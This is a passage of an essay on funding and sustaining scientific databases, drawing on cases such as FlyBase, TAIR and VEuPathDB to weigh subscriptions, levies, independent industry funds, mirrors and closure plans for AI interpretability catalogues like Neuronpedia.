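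Nature News reported that 46 researchers had signed an open letter of protest. The Genetics Society of America's *Action alert support model organism database funding* reprints the letter with a request for more signatures. According to the letter, the federal government spent over $5 billion a year on model-organism research, so the five databases cost about 0.35% as much as the research they served. This is a strong argument that the databases were cheap, but it didn't settle which institute should pay for them. Sternberg and colleagues report that by 2024 WormBase's funding had fallen to less than half its 2010 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

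The agency also wanted the databases to merge, and in 2016 several of them formed the Alliance of Genome Resources. Sharing software should cost less than maintaining a separate system for each species, and users can compare a worm gene with its fly and human counterparts in one place. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that a shared system may be slower to add features for one species, because the teams for the other species have to agree on a common format. FlyBase aims to complete its move to the shared system by 2028.

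When FlyBase lost its grant, the Alliance kept its grant because the money went to other universities. A merged database is therefore safer from a funding cut aimed at one university, but not from a cut by the genome institute, which funds both FlyBase and the Alliance.

### Subscriptions and fees

The *Arabidopsis* database, TAIR, had to find other money sooner. In 2009 the US National Science Foundation told TAIR's staff that it would cut their funding by 25% a year and end it in 2013. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how four remaining employees founded a non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging for subscriptions in 2014. Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually.

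Phoenix set each university's price based on how much its researchers used the site. By October 2015, subscribers included China, Switzerland, 146 individual institutions and ten companies. Universities and other non-profit institutions supplied 55% of the income, governments 27% and companies 16%. The 240 people who paid for themselves supplied only 2%. That small share is discouraging for FlyBase, which has to persuade laboratories one at a time. A university library can buy access for hundreds of people, including students who would never pay for it themselves and researchers who visit the site twice a year.

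Non-subscribers could still see a few recent pages each month, and most data became free after a year. Students on courses that used the database and researchers in the poorest countries paid nothing. Visits in a ten-week period fell by only about 2% between 2013 and 2015, while page views rose. But only about half of the internet addresses that used the site in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions, so the other half may have had to work with older data. These figures come from Reiser and colleagues, who ran the company, and cover its early years, so they don't establish that the system still works as well.

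A one-year delay before records become free would do more harm in interpretability than in plant biology. A plant gene's function is still useful to know after a year, but Google released the first Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and replaced that model with Gemma 3 seven months later. Many researchers might have moved to another model by the time a catalogue's records became free.

VEuPathDB, a group of databases on parasites, fungi and the insects that spread disease, charges laboratories according to their size and how often they use the site. It lost its federal funding in September 2024, and its sites went offline for two to three weeks. Donors, including the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Open Philanthropy, paid to bring them back, according to VEuPathDB.

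VEuPathDB (2025) then asked its users about fees and got 1,862 responses. Of those who answered the question, 79% said a fee would or might be appropriate, though the survey's summary gives 75%. Users objected on both principled and practical grounds. Some grants forbid spending on database subscriptions, and others allow it only if the original proposal included the cost. Researchers in Brazil, Argentina and India described problems with international payments. When the subscriptions began, SOVE's *Call for Candidates and information about VectorBase*, a notice to researchers who study disease-carrying insects, stated that nobody had budgeted for them. According to Tello-Ruiz of Phoenix Bioinformatics, VEuPathDB was combining subscriptions with competitive grants by March 2026.

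Voluntary payments avoid these barriers but usually raise less. Reiser and colleagues tried voluntary sponsorship by companies before they introduced subscriptions, and concluded that it rewards free riders and penalises the companies that pay. They also note that membership dues covered only about a third of the preprint server arXiv's costs, despite its large donor base.

European governments have recently committed more public money. *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026) lists €30 million for the protein database UniProt, €19 million for GENCODE, which maps human and mouse genes, and €8 million for Europe PMC, a library of biomedical papers. All three are free to use. But they are large, established resources, and smaller databases have to compete for another €8 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster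 key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026). The grants to the three large resources still have to pass an evaluation.

### What closure would lose

A frozen copy of a database preserves its files but doesn't retain the people who understand them. For *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed people about nine long-lived life-science databases and asked what would happen if each one closed. The paper names seven, including WormAtlas, which holds tens of thousands of images of worm anatomy, and the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a collection of digitised books and papers on species. Participants expected data to become harder for users to get and reuse. They also expected to lose specialists and the chance to train new ones.

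These are mostly predictions, and people who run a database have reasons to stress its value. But some of the harm had already begun. Staff were spending time looking for money and competing for fewer grants. The University of Illinois Library's *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (2025) adds that many participants feared a return to less coordinated science, in which new findings would be harder to interpret alongside old ones. In fly research, for example, each laboratory would again have to work out for itself whether two papers were about the same allele.

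Two of the nine databases have recently changed hosts, which shows that a database can move rather than close. WormAtlas moved from a medical college in New York to the University of Illinois. The Biodiversity Heritage Library lost the Smithsonian Institution as its administrative host after more than twenty years, and another non-profit organisation now provides its legal and financial framework. Both moves needed a willing new host and people who knew the collection well enough to transfer it.

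Reiser and colleagues cite a survey of 326 databases listed in 1997, of which 62% were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have direct support from governments or institutions. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* found that nearly half of the fossil databases it examined became inactive within five years, about the length of a large research grant. A database of plankton fossils lasted much longer, but it depended on a single expert and intermittent grants, and users lost access after a cyberattack on the museum that held it.

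### The money behind interpretability's catalogues

Neuronpedia accepts donations through its *Decode* page, which covers Neuronpedia, SAELens and related projects. Ashgro, a non-profit, is the fiscal host and handles the donations, much as the Biodiversity Heritage Library's new host does for the library. The page lists one donor, David Chanin, who has worked on several of the SAE studies described earlier. It doesn't list grants, so readers can infer little about the project's income from the lack of other names.

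The shared arrangement reduces administrative work but concentrates risk. If Decode ran out of money or its founder left, the main catalogue of features and the main register of dictionaries could lose support at the same time. Many of the weights are stored on a third site, Hugging Face, whose owner could change its prices or rules.

Neuronpedia's donation page lists more than four terabytes of public data, which would cost about $80 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running models for visitors costs much more. At $2 an hour, renting one suitable processor all year would cost about $17,500, and a large model needs several. But one employee at FlyBase's average of $125,000 would cost more than seven such processors. As in biology, most of the cost of a well-kept catalogue would be staff.

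The National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large open models for researchers, depends on public money. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for it in 2024. Like FlyBase, it is a national service that receives federal money through a project led by one university, in this case Northeastern. A dispute between the government and Northeastern could therefore interrupt experiments at many other universities. A replacement host would also need expensive hardware, whereas a copy of FlyBase's website can run on an ordinary server.

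Goodfire, the company that released SAEs for two Llama models, raised $50 million from investors in April 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. That is as much as FlyBase's grant would provide in 25 years. But investors expect a return, and a free catalogue helps produce one only if it attracts customers, staff or attention. Goodfire could reasonably stop maintaining a public SAE once its customers had moved to newer models.

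Google and Anthropic pay for their own public releases and can change their priorities without consulting outsiders. Both companies' interpretability teams have already changed course, as described earlier. These changes may be sensible, but they give little reason to expect either company to maintain old dictionaries.

### Funders' interests

A funder can influence a database without changing its entries. Suppose a database gets most of its money from one AI company, and a researcher submits evidence that a circuit published by that company doesn't appear on a second set of prompts. The editors may ask for more checks than usual because they are worried about next year's budget. The company also has an interest in the result if it uses interpretability to argue that its models are safe.

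Anthropic, which develops AI models, invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so it has a financial interest in a company that builds tools for examining models. This doesn't make Goodfire's research wrong, but a database that accepts releases or money from Goodfire should disclose the connection.

Charities have no product to sell, but they may care about only some of a catalogue's uses. On its donation page, Neuronpedia argues that understanding AI could help align more powerful systems. A donor persuaded by this might pay for pages on the newest models but see little point in correcting labels for GPT-2, even though researchers still need old models for comparison.

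Government funding can also change with policy, as it did for FlyBase. The Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* reports that changes in US policy had harmed more than half of the major databases represented at a recent meeting. New restrictions on payments to partners abroad were a particular problem. Such payments had supported FlyBase's curators in Cambridge.

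### Several funders and a small levy

The simplest protection is to have several funders whose money arrives separately. FlyBase had a federal grant and user fees, but both passed through the same award and stopped together.

If FlyBase's $2 million grant was 90% of its income, its total income was about $2.2 million a year. The US teams waited about ten months for their funding to resume, so replacing the whole grant from a reserve during that time would have taken about $1.7 million. If five funders had each paid a fifth of FlyBase's income through separate contracts, losing one for ten months would have left a gap of about $370,000, which FlyBase and its supporters might have covered without layoffs.

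Five contracts also mean five sets of reports and renewal dates, which is a lot of work for a small team. The funders have to make their decisions independently, because five charities that take advice from the same few people might all withdraw in the same year.

A levy would give databases a more predictable income. *The missing link in FAIR data policy* (Poveda, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that funders reserve about 1% of their research budgets for core databases. It draws on *Funding knowledgebases* (Gabella, Durinx and Appel, 2018), which examined ways to pay for UniProt. One per cent of the $5 billion mentioned in the 2016 protest letter would be $50 million, nearly three times what the genome institute was then spending on the five databases.

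Some evidence suggests that dedicated public money works. *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture* found that databases with their own line in the US government's budget, such as the maize database, had the most stable funding of the group. However, a levy takes money from other research and can protect old databases that have stopped being useful. Poveda and colleagues therefore want databases to compete for the money and funders to judge them by their value instead of their size or age.

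A levy on grants would raise much less for interpretability. If funders gave out a hypothetical $50 million a year in interpretability grants, a 1% levy would bring in $500,000, enough for four people at FlyBase's average cost per person. It would also miss the large amount of research that companies pay for themselves. Funders could still start with a small levy, since even two curators could do a good deal of checking. They should review it every few years in case researchers have stopped using the kind of catalogue it supports.

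### Laboratory money at arm's length

Companies that use open interpretability tools could reasonably help pay for them. To limit their influence, they could put money into a common fund run by an independent organisation, which would employ the curators and decide what to include. Each company would commit for several years and pay in advance, so it couldn't punish an unwelcome entry by withholding the next payment. No company would supply more than, say, a quarter of the income. The fund would publish all contributions, including free computing time, which is worth as much as cash to a project that runs large models.

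This would reduce conflicts of interest but not remove them. The fund would still depend on renewals, and companies might all lose interest at once if the field changed direction. The fund would be safer as a supplement to public or charitable money than as a replacement for it.

A catalogue could also charge heavy users for computing, as stock centres charge for each strain. Looking up a feature costs almost nothing, so lookups could stay free, but a company that wanted to run a million prompts through Neuronpedia's servers would pay. Charging for the records would be much harder, because Neuronpedia has already released its code and data under a licence that lets anyone set up a free copy.

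### Copies and a closure plan

Several universities could each pay for the modest amount of storage needed to keep a full copy of the public data. They would need to include both the dictionaries on Hugging Face and Neuronpedia's records, and to check each file against a published checksum. The copies should also be in different countries and under different owners, because the project could lose two copies at once if both were with the same cloud company and it couldn't pay the bill.

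Even with copies, somebody would still have to run regular loading tests like those suggested earlier and update the instructions when a test failed.

Projects also need to decide what will happen to their data if they close. *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* reports that its authors know of no system, at the National Institutes of Health or any other funder, for guiding databases through a shutdown or hosting their data afterwards. It recommends depositing the files in a general archive and forwarding old web addresses there. Depositing them is much easier if the project has used plain, standard files from the start, because an archive can keep those without running the original database software.

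For an interpretability catalogue, a one-page plan could cover the following points:

- the amount of money left at which closure work begins, such as nine months' costs
- the person or board with authority to begin it
- an archive that has already agreed to take the data
- a final dated release, with a list of known errors and unfinished corrections
- a way to keep old links working
- a reserve to pay the staff who do all this

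The reserve is the part projects are most likely to leave out, because funders prefer to pay for new work. FlyBase's experience gives a rough idea of its size. Perrimon's worst-case plan in 2025 was to freeze the database and raise enough to employ two or three people to move it into the Alliance. At $125,000 each, they would cost $250,000–375,000 a year. A smaller catalogue with no curated papers to convert might need one person for six months, or about $62,500.

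That person's work would determine whether links in old citations still worked. Someone who followed a link to feature 14891 after Neuronpedia had closed should still find a plain page with the feature's label, model and dictionary, the passages that activated it, and the results of any tests. The page couldn't run a new sentence through the model, but it could link to archived weights and to instructions that had worked on the day the site closed.
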